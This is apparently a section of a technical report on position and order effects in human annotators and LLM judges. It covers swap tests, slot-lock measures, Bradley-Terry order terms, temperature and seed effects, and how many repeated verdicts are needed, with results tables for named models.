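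But Wedgwood and colleagues randomly assigned the letters A and B after people had voted, so the human share would be near 50% whatever the annotators did. Even if every annotator had always picked the answer on the left, about half of the chosen answers would have been labeled A and half B. The models read the pairs in the shuffled order, so their lean toward B is a real order effect. Testing people the same way would require knowing the order in which they originally saw the answers.

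### Few recent tests, and hardly any with long answers

Few recent experiments show people the same pair in both orders. Researchers more often run this test on AI judges. For example, *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, reports swap errors for eight AI judges.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a test in which human annotators saw some pairs of responses again, after a substantial delay and in reverse order. Their judgments were highly stable, but they were rating how similar the two responses were. "A resembles B" and "B resembles A" mean the same thing, so order is less likely to affect such a rating than a choice between the two.

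There is particularly little evidence about long answers, which matter most for current chatbots. Watts and colleagues limited answers to 300 words. An annotator comparing two 2,000-word answers might forget much of the first by the end of the second, or might read the first carefully and skim the second. These effects would push the choice in opposite directions, so we can't predict from a result for short answers even which position annotators would favor.

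### People also disagree with themselves

An annotator who changes their preference when two responses are shown in the opposite order might have changed it even if the order had stayed the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both responses, one with access to facts about the participant and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 51 cases (68%).

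Participants repeated strong preferences more often than weak ones. They again preferred a response they had first called "much better" in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) for one they had called "slightly better". The samples are too small to establish how large this difference is, and the overall repeat rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some who didn't repeat their preference may have chosen a tie rather than the other response.

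A self-agreement rate this low can occur without an order effect. Someone who picks the better of two responses 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will agree with themselves 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If the researchers had reversed every pair at the second session and found the same 68%, this inconsistency could easily have been mistaken for an order effect.

This also helps explain why *PARIKSHA* found much higher consistency even with the answers reversed. A majority vote of three such annotators would pick the better response 89.6% of the time and give the same answer on a repeat 81% of the time, because voting cancels some individual errors. Many of the pairs were probably also easier to judge.

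In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some of these unstable answers are not preferences. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Researchers call an answer a non-attitude when the respondent has no opinion but answers anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

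Researchers looked for cases in which the same annotator had rated very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of conversations rated by the people who had them, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (19.9%). In 44 of the 136, the prompt, response and model were identical. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. This breakdown covers only the inconsistent cases and relies on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

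In PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts were, including seven pairs of similar prompts. Ratings for the two prompts in a pair differed by at least 15 points in 35.7% of cases. Some of these differences were justified, since the prompts in four of the pairs differed in how harmful they were. In the other three pairs, the prompts asked for the same thing in different words, yet 16.7% of the paired ratings were more than 30 points apart.

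Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings may be mechanical, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

These are ratings, not choices between two outputs, so we can't estimate b from them. Ghafouri and colleagues propose measuring order consistency as the share of pairs on which an annotator gives the same answer in both orders, but their experiments test repetition and wording instead. Their findings matter here because when an annotator has no preference, the quality gap is near zero, and that is where an order term of a given size changes the most verdicts.

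### Order across a session

The effects discussed so far come from the order of the two outputs within a pair. The order in which annotators answer questions and judge items can also influence their labels.

*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) summarizes a 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Only the order of the questions changed, not the tweets. Annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3% when it came second. Order had a much smaller effect on offensive language, which they found in 33.8% of tweets when that question came first and in 35.4% when it came second.

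Earlier items can also affect how annotators label later ones. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, examined three crowdsourced datasets for links between each label and the ones before it. They found that after giving one label, an annotator may become more likely to repeat it or to avoid it, and that a poor item can raise or lower the score of the next.

Pairwise comparisons offer some protection against the influence of earlier items. If a terrible pair makes an annotator more generous toward the next one, both outputs in that next pair benefit, and the choice between them need not change. Comparisons don't protect against button habits, such as a tendency to press "right" after "left" and "left" after "right". The two sides can still win equally often over a whole session, so the first-slot win rate would not reveal the habit. But if the interface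 also alternates which side the new model appears on, the habit will make the annotator favor the same model for long stretches. Strict alternation therefore leaves this problem even though it balances the slots. Choosing the side at random for each pair breaks the pattern.

The sequence in which annotators see the comparisons can also distort a swap test. If all the reversed copies come at the end of a session, some verdicts will change because annotators are tired. A better design shows each order first to half of the annotators and spreads the reversed copies through the session, far enough from the originals that people are unlikely to remember their first answer.

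## How strong are order effects in AI judges, and what changes them?

Order effects are easier to test in a language model than in a person, because a model can judge a pair in both orders within seconds and without remembering its first answer. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Peiyi Wang and colleagues, 2023) documented that swapping two responses can flip a judge's verdict. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, cite this as one of the early demonstrations. Judges from 2025 and 2026 still show the effect, which ranges from barely detectable in some to deciding most verdicts in others. The same judge can favour the first response in one task and the second in another.

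### Measures of order sensitivity

Suppose a judge has seen every pair in both orders and cannot declare a tie. Two measures complement its first-slot win rate. Consistency is the share of pairs on which it chose the same output both times. A slot lock, a term from *PRIMEAPE*, is the share of pairs on which the same slot won both times, counted separately for the first slot and the second. Four invented judges show how these measures can disagree:

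| Invented judge | First-slot win rate | Consistency | First-slot lock | Second-slot lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better output | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Always picks the first output | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the first output on half the pairs and the second on the rest | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The first-slot win rate is 50% both for the perfect judge and for the one whose every verdict depends on the slot. Consistency is zero for both judges that follow the slot, so it doesn't show which slot a judge favors. The two locks give the most information, and they determine the first-slot win rate, which is 50% plus half the difference between the first-slot lock and the second-slot lock.

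Many studies also let the judge declare a tie, so swapping the order can change the verdict without the same slot winning both times. *PRIMEAPE* tested twelve judges this way on 2,205 pairs in seven languages, with separate verdicts for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Its position score averages the verdicts over both orders, counting +1 for the first slot, −1 for the second and 0 for a tie. The last column of the next table is 100 minus the other three percentages.

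| Judge | Position score | Same verdict in both orders | First slot won both | Second slot won both | Tie in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 31.1% | 45.7% | 3.5% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.19 | 70.9% | 14.5% | 1.5% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.16 | 67.0% | 22.1% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 87.4% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 68.1% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 21.3% |
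| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 83.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% | 9.7% |
| Average of all twelve | +0.14 | 64.8% | 15.0% | 4.2% | 16.0% |

Qwen3-32B favored neither slot by much, yet nearly a third of its verdicts changed when the responses were swapped, mostly to or from a tie. Llama 3.3 70B was about as consistent but clearly favored the first slot. Pairs where it chose the same slot in both orders account for only 0.13 of its position score of 0.19. The rest must come from pairs it called a tie in only one order, and the numbers add up only if it chose the first slot in the other order for nearly all of them.

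A judge can also have a strong order term and still change few verdicts. As the previous section noted, if one order term b applies to all pairs, the first-slot lock divided by the second-slot lock is e^(2b). A standard way of adding ties to the Bradley-Terry model leaves this ratio unchanged. The ratio gives a b of about −0.9 for GPT-5 and +0.6 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5's order term is larger in size, but only about half as many of its verdicts changed (16.8% against 33.0%), presumably because the responses differed more clearly by its judgments. These values of b are rough because b may vary with the language and the criterion.

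The figures for the weakest judges are less reliable. Qwen2.5-7B gave a usable verdict in both orders in only 60.4% of cases, and its row describes only those cases.

### Newer judges on closely matched responses

The eight judges in *LLMAdBench* are more recent and include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Swap error is the share of verdicts that change when the order does, including changes to or from a tie, so it equals 100% minus consistency. The judges' swap error averaged 31.40%, and the most stable judge's was 24.36%.

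These results don't establish that the models are less stable than GPT-5 was on *PRIMEAPE*. The two responses in each pair contained the same answer and advertised the same product, differing only in where the advertisement appeared and slightly in its wording. The median advertisement was 25 words long and the median response 194, so most of the text was identical. The prompt also told the judges to choose a tie whenever they were uncertain. A judge undecided between a tie and a slight preference could therefore produce a swap error without favouring either slot, and we can't tell from the rate alone how often this happened.

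Swap error was lower when a label marked the advertisement as sponsored (28.93%) than when the advertisement was unmarked (33.87%). The label may have made the difference between the two versions easier to judge, but the study did not test why the rates differed.

### Order terms for three judges on the same data

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimated an order term, β, for each of three judges on 1,000 pairs of machine-written news summaries from SummEval. The term is positive if the judge favours the summary shown first and negative if it favours the second. It is added to the first summary's score and subtracted from the second's, which shifts the log-odds by 2β, so b in this report equals 2β.

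| Judge | β | b = 2β | Pairs on which the first slot won both | Pairs on which the second slot won both | b from the ratio of the two counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.22 | 38 | 68 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.14 | 27 | 273 | −1.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | −4.70 | 1 | 794 | −3.34 |

These values of b imply that if two summaries were equally good and the judge did not call a tie, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would pick the second one 55% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 76% and Claude Haiku 4.5 99%. On 794 of the 1,000 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders. It was also among the judges whose verdicts flipped most often in Cai and colleagues' tests on Chatbot Arena, so its order sensitivity is not limited to summaries.

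The simple ratio agrees well with the fitted values for the first two judges. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the ratio depends on a single pair, which is far too little data to tell −3 from −5. The fitted value is also uncertain. In a simulation with a true β of 2.0, Zhang and colleagues' method estimated 1.40, so its estimate of a large effect can have the right direction but the wrong size.

The paper describes DeepSeek-V4-Flash as effectively unaffected by position, because the range of plausible values for its β includes zero. But the 68 to 38 split suggests a slight lean toward the second slot, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time if the pairs were independent. The paper also suggests that the opposing order effects of different judges cancel when a model combines them, but these three judges all lean toward the second slot, so their effects can't cancel.

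### Model size and family

Larger models tend to depend less on order than smaller ones from the same family. Qwen2.5-7B had a position score of +0.48 and Qwen2.5-72B one of +0.13. Brocai and Becker asked judges which of two school texts was easier to understand. Gemma 3 4B gave the same answer in both orders for 22% of pairs, compared with 76% for Gemma 3 12B. But GPT-5.4-mini was less consistent than the smaller GPT-5.4-nano at grading student essays (73% against 79%). These comparisons also can't isolate the effect of size, since models of different sizes may differ in their training.

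A judge's developer is a poor predictor of its order effects. Claude Sonnet 4 had a position score of zero on *PRIMEAPE*, while Claude Haiku 4.5 usually picked whichever summary came second. Xu and colleagues fitted an order term of −2.4 for DeepSeek-chat, but DeepSeek-V3 had a position score of +0.01.

### The favoured slot depends on the task

GPT-4o-mini favoured the first slot on *PRIMEAPE* and the second slot on the SummEval summaries. On *PRIMEAPE*, it chose the first slot in both orders about three times as often as it chose the second slot in both. On SummEval, it chose the second slot in both orders ten times as often as the first. The prompts differed as well as the texts, with one prompt asking for verdicts on five criteria in a single reply and the other asking for a single letter.

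Brocai and Becker found the same kind of reversal within one study. Their six judges compared 200 texts from each of two collections, with every pair shown in both orders. In CLEAR, teachers had compared excerpts from school texts to decide which were easier for students. In ASAP 2.0, graders had scored students' argumentative essays from 1 to 6. In the next table, close pairs are the quarter with the smallest gaps in the human ratings, and far pairs are the quarter with the largest.

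| Judge | First slot's share of changed verdicts: CLEAR | First slot's share of changed verdicts: ASAP | Consistency on close and far pairs: CLEAR | Consistency on close and far pairs: ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61% | 21% | 72%, 90% | 74%, 85% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97% | 3% | 66%, 96% | 62%, 84% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 89% | 2% | 70%, 92% | 65%, 94% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 89% | 2% | 73%, 97% | 77%, 94% |
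| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 9%, 46% | 19%, 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 86% | 57%, 96% | 78%, 95% |

When swapping the order of two texts changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, the model had almost always picked whichever came first if they were school texts and whichever came second if they were essays. Both Ministral models showed the same pattern, while both Gemma models favoured the first position for both kinds of text. These four open-weight judges ran without random sampling, so only the order can explain their changed verdicts.

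These results show that a correction estimated on one task can make matters worse on another, but they don't show which feature of the task is responsible. The essay prompt asked a different question, included a long list of criteria and reproduced the article the students had read, and any of these could be the cause.

The order effect can vary with the criterion even when the texts are the same. In *PRIMEAPE*, the average position score was +0.20 for relevance and +0.06 for naturalness. Part of that difference may come from ties, because calling more ties on a criterion moves its score closer to zero. Scores also varied by language, from +0.07 to +0.09 in Hindi, Yoruba and French, and from +0.20 to +0.21 in English, Norwegian and Spanish. The English part used additional prompts and older response models, so the gap may not be due to language.

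A judge's bias towards either slot also distorts measurements of how well it agrees with people. In *PRIMEAPE*, human annotators preferred response A to response B in 58% to 64% of non-tied judgments on every criterion except safety. A judge that favours the first slot will agree with such labels more often when A comes first, without judging any better. If people chose output i in the running example, the judge would agree with them 76.9% of the time with i first and 40.1% of the time with i second.

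### Close pairs change most often

In both collections, all six of Brocai and Becker's judges were less consistent on pairs close in quality than on pairs far apart. *Judging the Judges* (Shi and colleagues, 2025), which Brocai and Becker cite as the most thorough analysis of position bias so far, also found a much stronger effect on pairs of similar quality.

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts a higher flip rate on close pairs even if the order term b stays constant, because a given b changes the most verdicts when the quality gap is near zero. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that the judge relies more on position for those pairs. To test that, a study would have to report the two slot locks separately for close and far pairs and check whether their ratio changes.

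Brocai and Becker argue that overall consistency is a poor way to choose a judge because it mostly reflects close pairs, where mistakes do little harm to a ranking. Gemma 3 4B was consistent on only 22% of the CLEAR pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, but the rankings built from their verdicts had similar correlations with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Across the twelve combinations of judge and collection, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on far pairs and 0.56 with consistency on all pairs, and the latter was not statistically significant. Twelve results from six models are a small sample, and the judges were all fairly small models working on educational texts.

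Preference data for reward models is less protected from order effects than a ranking built from comparisons in both orders. In such a ranking, a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie, and each text's rank depends on many other comparisons. A preference pair may get only one label, in one order, and its two outputs are probably close in quality if the same generator wrote both. Order changes the most labels under these conditions.

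### Good options and poor options

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) found in *Fragile Preferences* that the position a model favours can depend on how good the two options are overall. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B which of two wall colours suited a child's room better and which of two job applicants was stronger. They sorted the colours and résumés into four tiers of quality and paired options from the same tier.

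In both domains, all three models favoured the first option in the highest tier and the second in the lowest, but they switched at different points. With colours, Claude 3 Haiku favoured the first option only in the top tier, GPT-4o-mini in the top two and Llama 3 8B in the top three. With résumés, Llama 3 8B switched after the second tier and the other two after the first.

This pattern comes from a small number of options. For each model, the researchers tested one pair of colours per tier, chosen because neither colour won consistently. They asked about each pair 50 times per order at each of three temperatures, which measures the model's response to those two colours precisely but gives little evidence about other colours of similar quality. Still, the same shift appeared in three models and two unrelated domains, so odd pairs are unlikely to explain all of it.

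Differences in text quality might explain some of the reversals between tasks. Judges mostly leaned toward the second slot on the SummEval summaries, which come from systems built in 2021 or earlier, and on the ASAP essays, which school students wrote. Most judges leaned toward the first slot on the responses in *PRIMEAPE*, which come from much more capable chatbots. This is speculation, since the tasks differ in many other ways. A proper test would use one prompt and one kind of text, and compare a judge's lean on pairs that people rated good with its lean on pairs they rated poor.

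In a dataset that mixes good and poor pairs, such a shift can cancel out in the first-slot win rate, as it does for the last invented judge in the first table. A team would then see the shift only by checking consistency or splitting the data.

Yin and colleagues also compared the effect of slot with the effects of other features that should not affect a hiring decision, such as gender. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini picked the applicant in its favoured slot in 93.6% of comparisons between two applicants of the same gender and 92.8% of comparisons between a man and a woman. It chose the woman in 54.8% of the mixed pairs. The order effect was larger than the gender effect in all three models, but these résumés were also close in quality.

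### Breaking ties and overriding preferences

A judge does little damage if it picks the first output only when it has no preference, but more if the slot overrides a preference it would otherwise have. The two cases look identical at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives its most likely answer. In Yin and colleagues' colour comparisons at temperature 0, every model chose the same slot at least 98% of the time in every tier, and each colour won about half of its comparisons.

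They repeated the comparisons at temperature 1, where the model samples its answers. In eight of the twelve combinations of model and tier, one colour now won significantly more often than the other across both orders. In those cases, the models had a preference that the order effect had hidden at temperature 0.

In the running example, the judge's log-odds of picking output i are 1.2 when i comes first and −0.4 when i comes second. If the judge samples its verdicts at temperature 1, it picks i 58.5% of the time over both orders, so its preference for i is visible. At temperature 0, it picks i when the log-odds are positive and the other output when they are negative. It therefore always picks whichever output comes first, and the two outputs tie.

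Tie-breaking and overriding a preference need not be separate mechanisms, because a constant order term b breaks ties when the gap between two responses is zero and overrides the preference when the gap is smaller than b. Rates of order sensitivity measured at different temperatures are not comparable, because the same judge will seem far more sensitive to order at temperature 0.

### The place or the label?

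In most judging prompts, the first output is also labelled A, so a judge that prefers the letter A would give the same verdicts as one that prefers the first output. The requested output format could also matter, for example if asking for the answer in a fixed structure made one letter more likely.

In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) tested order effects in Qwen3-VL-4B as a judge of images. For each of 300 prompts, the model picked the best of three or four generated images. It saw each set in three orders, with a different image first each time. It picked the first image in 48.8% of 900 calls, whereas an even spread across positions would have given 27.8%, and its choice changed with the order on 59.7% of the prompts. The outputs were not randomly sampled, so these changes came from the order. Seo also varied the label letters and the output format and found that neither caused the preference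 for the first image, which suggests that the image's position in the prompt did.

That conclusion applies to one small model choosing among images. Seo added the tests after seeing the main results and labels them exploratory. An 8-billion-parameter judge showed almost no preference for any position, so presenting images one after another does not always produce the effect. The smaller judge also responded to content. In 57.9% of calls, it chose an image from the generator that people rated highest, about twice as often as an even spread would produce. But for one prompt, about a family lunch in Chile, it picked the first image in all three orders, and the human ratings of those three images were 0.00, 0.50 and 0.83 out of 1.

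Ruling out the letters does not explain why a model favours a position in the prompt. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with an implicit standard learned in training. It would then overrate a first option that beats the standard and underrate one that falls short, which would explain why the favoured position changes with the options' quality. They offer this only as a possibility, and it does not fit all their results. When GPT-4o-mini chose among three colours from the second-lowest tier at temperature 0, it picked the one in the middle position every time.

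## How can an order effect be told from a judge's own randomness?

A language model, like a human annotator, may change its verdict after a swap purely by chance. Suppose a judge is unaffected by order and picks the better of two outputs with probability 0.7, independently each time. One of its verdicts will be right and the other wrong on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of swapped pairs. Its verdicts would disagree equally often if it judged each pair twice in the same order.

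A judge that samples its verdicts can contradict itself when a pair of answers appears in reverse order, even if it has no order effect. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that, across 1,120 reversed pairs, Llama 3 8B contradicted itself on 76.2%, Qwen3 4B on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. The paper labels these rates positional bias, but if the judges sampled their verdicts, chance alone could explain the two lower ones. A judge with no order effect would match Qwen's rate by picking the better answer two-thirds of the time, and Gemini's by picking it about 85% of the time. Llama's rate is too high for chance alone, which can cause contradictions on at most 50% of pairs, or 67% if the judge can also declare a tie.

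Comparing the two slot locks is a partial check, since chance alone would make them about equal (21% each in the example). But equal locks don't rule out an order effect, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out across pairs.

### Repeating as well as swapping

The remedy is to ask about each pair at least twice in each order. Let p1 be the chance that output i wins when it comes first and p2 the chance that it wins when it comes second, and assume that every call is independent. Two verdicts from opposite orders disagree with probability

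across = p1(1 − p2) + p2(1 − p1) = p1 + p2 − 2·p1·p2

Two verdicts from the same order disagree with probability 2·p1(1 − p1) if i is first and 2·p2(1 − p2) if i is second. The mean of these is

within = p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2) = p1 + p2 − p1² − p2²

Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the effect of order:

across − within = p1² − 2·p1·p2 + p2² = (p1 − p2)²

In the running example, p1 is 76.9% and p2 is 40.1%. Two verdicts disagree 55.3% of the time when the order is swapped and 41.8% of the time when it stays the same. The difference, 13.5 percentage points, is the square of the 36.7-point swing (0.367² ≈ 0.135). About three-quarters of the contradictions on this pair would have occurred even without a swap. For the 70% judge, both rates are 42%.

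Repeating pairs in the same order can distinguish judges that look identical after a single swap. For example, one judge might toss a coin for every verdict, while another always picks the better output on half of the pairs, the first slot on a quarter, and the second slot on the remaining quarter. With one verdict per order, both judges would be expected to pick the same output twice on 50% of pairs, the first slot twice on 25%, and the second slot twice on 25%. But when a pair is repeated in the same order, the coin-tossing judge contradicts itself half the time and the other judge never does.

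Because the formula squares the swing, opposite order effects on different pairs don't cancel in the average, but the estimate is also less sensitive. With 1,000 pairs, two verdicts per order and a judge like the 70% one, chance typically moves the estimate by up to 2.3 points either side of zero, which is the square of a 15-point swing (0.15² ≈ 0.023). The first-slot win rate from the same 4,000 verdicts could reveal a swing of about 3 points, but only if the judge favoured the same slot throughout, so it makes sense to calculate both.

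Estimating p1 and p2 from a few repeats and squaring the difference overstates the order effect, because random errors in the two estimates also make them differ. With two verdicts per order, this method gives an average of 21% for the 70% judge, whose true value is zero. Counting disagreements between individual verdicts, as above, avoids the problem.

In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to the wording of the judge's prompt. They split the chance that two randomly chosen verdicts disagree into parts due to order, wording, the interaction of the two, and randomness between calls. With one wording and no ties, the order part is half of (p1 − p2)², because two randomly chosen verdicts come from opposite orders only half the time. In the running example, order contributes 6.7 percentage points of the 48.6% total disagreement.

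Researchers tested their correction for small numbers of repeats by giving a Qwen model identical prompts under different labels, so the true effect of wording was zero. With two calls per combination, the uncorrected estimate was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005. Slightly negative estimates are normal, and a team should keep them because rounding them up to zero would bias the average.

On 50 items, randomness between calls made up 76.3% of disagreement for Qwen3.6 and 88.5% for GPT-OSS. For Gemma 3 27B and Claude Haiku 4.5, order was the largest source of disagreement. The same rate of contradictions after a swap could therefore be mostly chance in one judge and mostly an order effect in another.

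All of this assumes that the calls are independent. If a provider returns a stored answer to a repeated prompt, verdicts within an order always agree, and ordinary randomness looks like an order effect. Human judges may remember and repeat their earlier answer, with a similar result. A provider could also confound the comparison by updating the model after all the calls in one order but before those in the other. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) describes a schedule that balances the conditions over time, and warns that causal claims about order need stable serving even at temperature 0.

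### Temperature 0

If the verdict is a single token, sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds by T. For the running example, this gives:

| Temperature | i wins when first | i wins when second | Disagreement within an order | Disagreement across orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 40.1% | 41.8% | 55.3% | 13.5% |
| 0.5 | 91.7% | 31.0% | 29.0% | 65.8% | 36.8% |
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 11.9% | 10.7% | 87.9% | 77.1% |
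| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

As the temperature falls, this judge becomes more repeatable and more dependent on order. At temperature 0, if the model's computation is exactly repeatable and the judge picks a different output after a swap, the order must be the cause, but the order effect may be tiny. For example, with a quality gap of 0.01 and an order term of 0.02, swapping the outputs changes the verdict every time at temperature 0. At temperature 1, moving an output from the same pair to the first slot raises its chance of winning by only one percentage point.

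Feng and colleagues observed a similar shift with wording. When they lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0, disagreement between repeated calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while the part due to wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. Votes balanced across the two orders also tied more often, as one would expect if order decided more of the individual verdicts.

High repeatability at temperature 0 is weak evidence of a good judge. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at this temperature, with response caching turned off and three to five repeats per item in the consistency tests. Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, yet their first-slot win rates on MT-Bench were 19.2 and 12.5 percentage points away from 50%. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which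 a judge gave each of 20 responses the same score in both rounds, for a reliability of exactly 1.000. The paper points out that a bad judge could have achieved the same.

In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment that combined repeated judgments with changes in prompt wording and response order. Twenty models compared three responses to one personal dilemma, two of them competitive and one deliberately generic. Each model judged a pair five times with each of two nearly identical prompts, in both orders, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Verdicts were most repeatable, and most consistent across orders, at temperature 0.

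Even at temperature 0, only 13 of the 20 models gave the same verdict every time they saw a pair in the same order. Tiny rounding differences on a server can change which token is most likely when two are nearly tied. Six of those 13 models reached the same verdict in both orders only 50% of the time, so order must have decided the other half of their comparisons.

This test was very small, and the generic response made some of the comparisons easy. In the main experiment, with 100 dilemmas and one verdict per order, the judges' average consistency was 49.2%, compared with about 80% in the small test with the same answer options. GPT-4 Turbo picked the first slot in both orders on 59.0% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 2.5%, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

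### Fixed judge seeds

Fixing the seed at a higher temperature hides randomness in another way. The judge reuses one random draw, so repeated calls agree even if it is almost equally likely to choose either output. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call this "fixed randomness". They had three small open models choose the best of five responses to each of 55 questions, 100 times with different seeds.

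At temperatures from 0.25 to 1, a standard measure of reliability, on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. At temperature 0 it was 1 for every judge. In a test at temperature 0.25, agreement between the three judges ranged from 0.167 to 1.00 depending on the seed, so studies using a single seed could have reported very different results. The responses to each question stayed in the same order, so these figures measure the judges' randomness and would not reveal an order effect.

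A fixed seed can imitate an order effect. Suppose the verdict is a single letter, A for the first output or B for the second, and the judge draws a number between 0 and 1 and outputs A if the number is below the probability of A. For the 70% judge, that probability is 0.7 when the better output comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. If the seed always produces 0.9, the judge outputs B in both orders. Across a dataset of such pairs, it would appear to always pick the second slot.

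Using a new seed for each pair but the same seed for both orders doesn't fully solve the problem. The 70% judge would then contradict itself on 60% of pairs instead of 42%, because the same draw pushes it toward the same letter both times. A team measuring disagreement can avoid this by using a new seed for every call.

### Fifty verdicts on the same pair

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (June 2026), Yagubyan measured the randomness of two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 questions from ten categories, including writing, coding and mathematics. Each question had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, chosen so that both were good. The judges compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1, with the answers in random order, and could declare a tie.

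Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but varied greatly between questions. The medians were 4% and 6%, while each judge had a rate above 20% on eight questions. The highest was 56%, on a reasoning question where GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict was a tie.

The paper's estimate that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun is too low, because two runs disagree when either one, but not both, gives the minority verdict. The results for individual questions imply that two of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the same pair disagree at least 18% of the time.

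These rates also reflect both chance and order, because the order varied between trials. Splitting each question's 50 verdicts by order would allow the subtraction above.

The paper's evidence for position bias is hard to interpret because the paper describes response A both as the response shown first and as GPT-4o-mini's answer, and it can't be both when the order is random. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, A won the majority on 21 of the 29 questions, which would be unlikely if A and B had equal chances (p = 0.024). With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, A won on 17. If A was GPT-4o-mini's answer, GPT-4o-mini may have preferred its own answers, a possibility that Yagubyan raises.

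At temperature 0, with ten trials per question, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still varied on seven questions, and its flip rate on one of them was 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the provider's systems. If the order was random in these runs too, an order effect could also explain this variation, because a judge that always picks the answer in the same position will pick each answer in about half of the trials.

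The judges also scored each answer separately 50 times. These scores are a cleaner measure of chance because order can't affect an answer scored on its own. Differences between runs accounted for 44.7% of the variance in scores. The average gap between the two answers was 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and Yagubyan argues that forced choices make such small differences look decisive. But both answers averaged more than 9, which left little room for the scores to differ.

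To test the effect of wording, Yagubyan had the judges compare the answers to ten questions 20 times with each of two prompts. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The second prompt also told the judge to think step by step, so the prompts differed in more than phrasing. Some of the changes could also be due to chance. If a judge picks one answer 60% of the time, two sets of 20 verdicts with the same prompt will have opposite majorities about 19% of the time. A second set of 20 verdicts with the original prompt would have shown how much of the change was due to the prompt.

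### How many repeats are enough?

Yagubyan simulated smaller experiments by drawing verdicts at random from the 50 and checking how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time. On average, the match rate reached 90% with about 3 verdicts and 95% with 11. On the 15 questions with an average flip rate of at least 10%, it reached 90% with 15 verdicts and was still below 95% with 50.

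The number of repeat verdicts needed depends mainly on how close the two outputs are. If a judge picks one output 70% of the time, a majority of 15 independent verdicts favours that output with 95% probability. Reaching the same probability takes about 65 verdicts if the judge picks it 60% of the time, and about 270 at 55%. Averages over many items need fewer repeats per item, because errors on different items partly cancel. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge at three temperatures. The correlation between its average scores and the intended level of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88, while the variance of its scores for individual items grew about tenfold.

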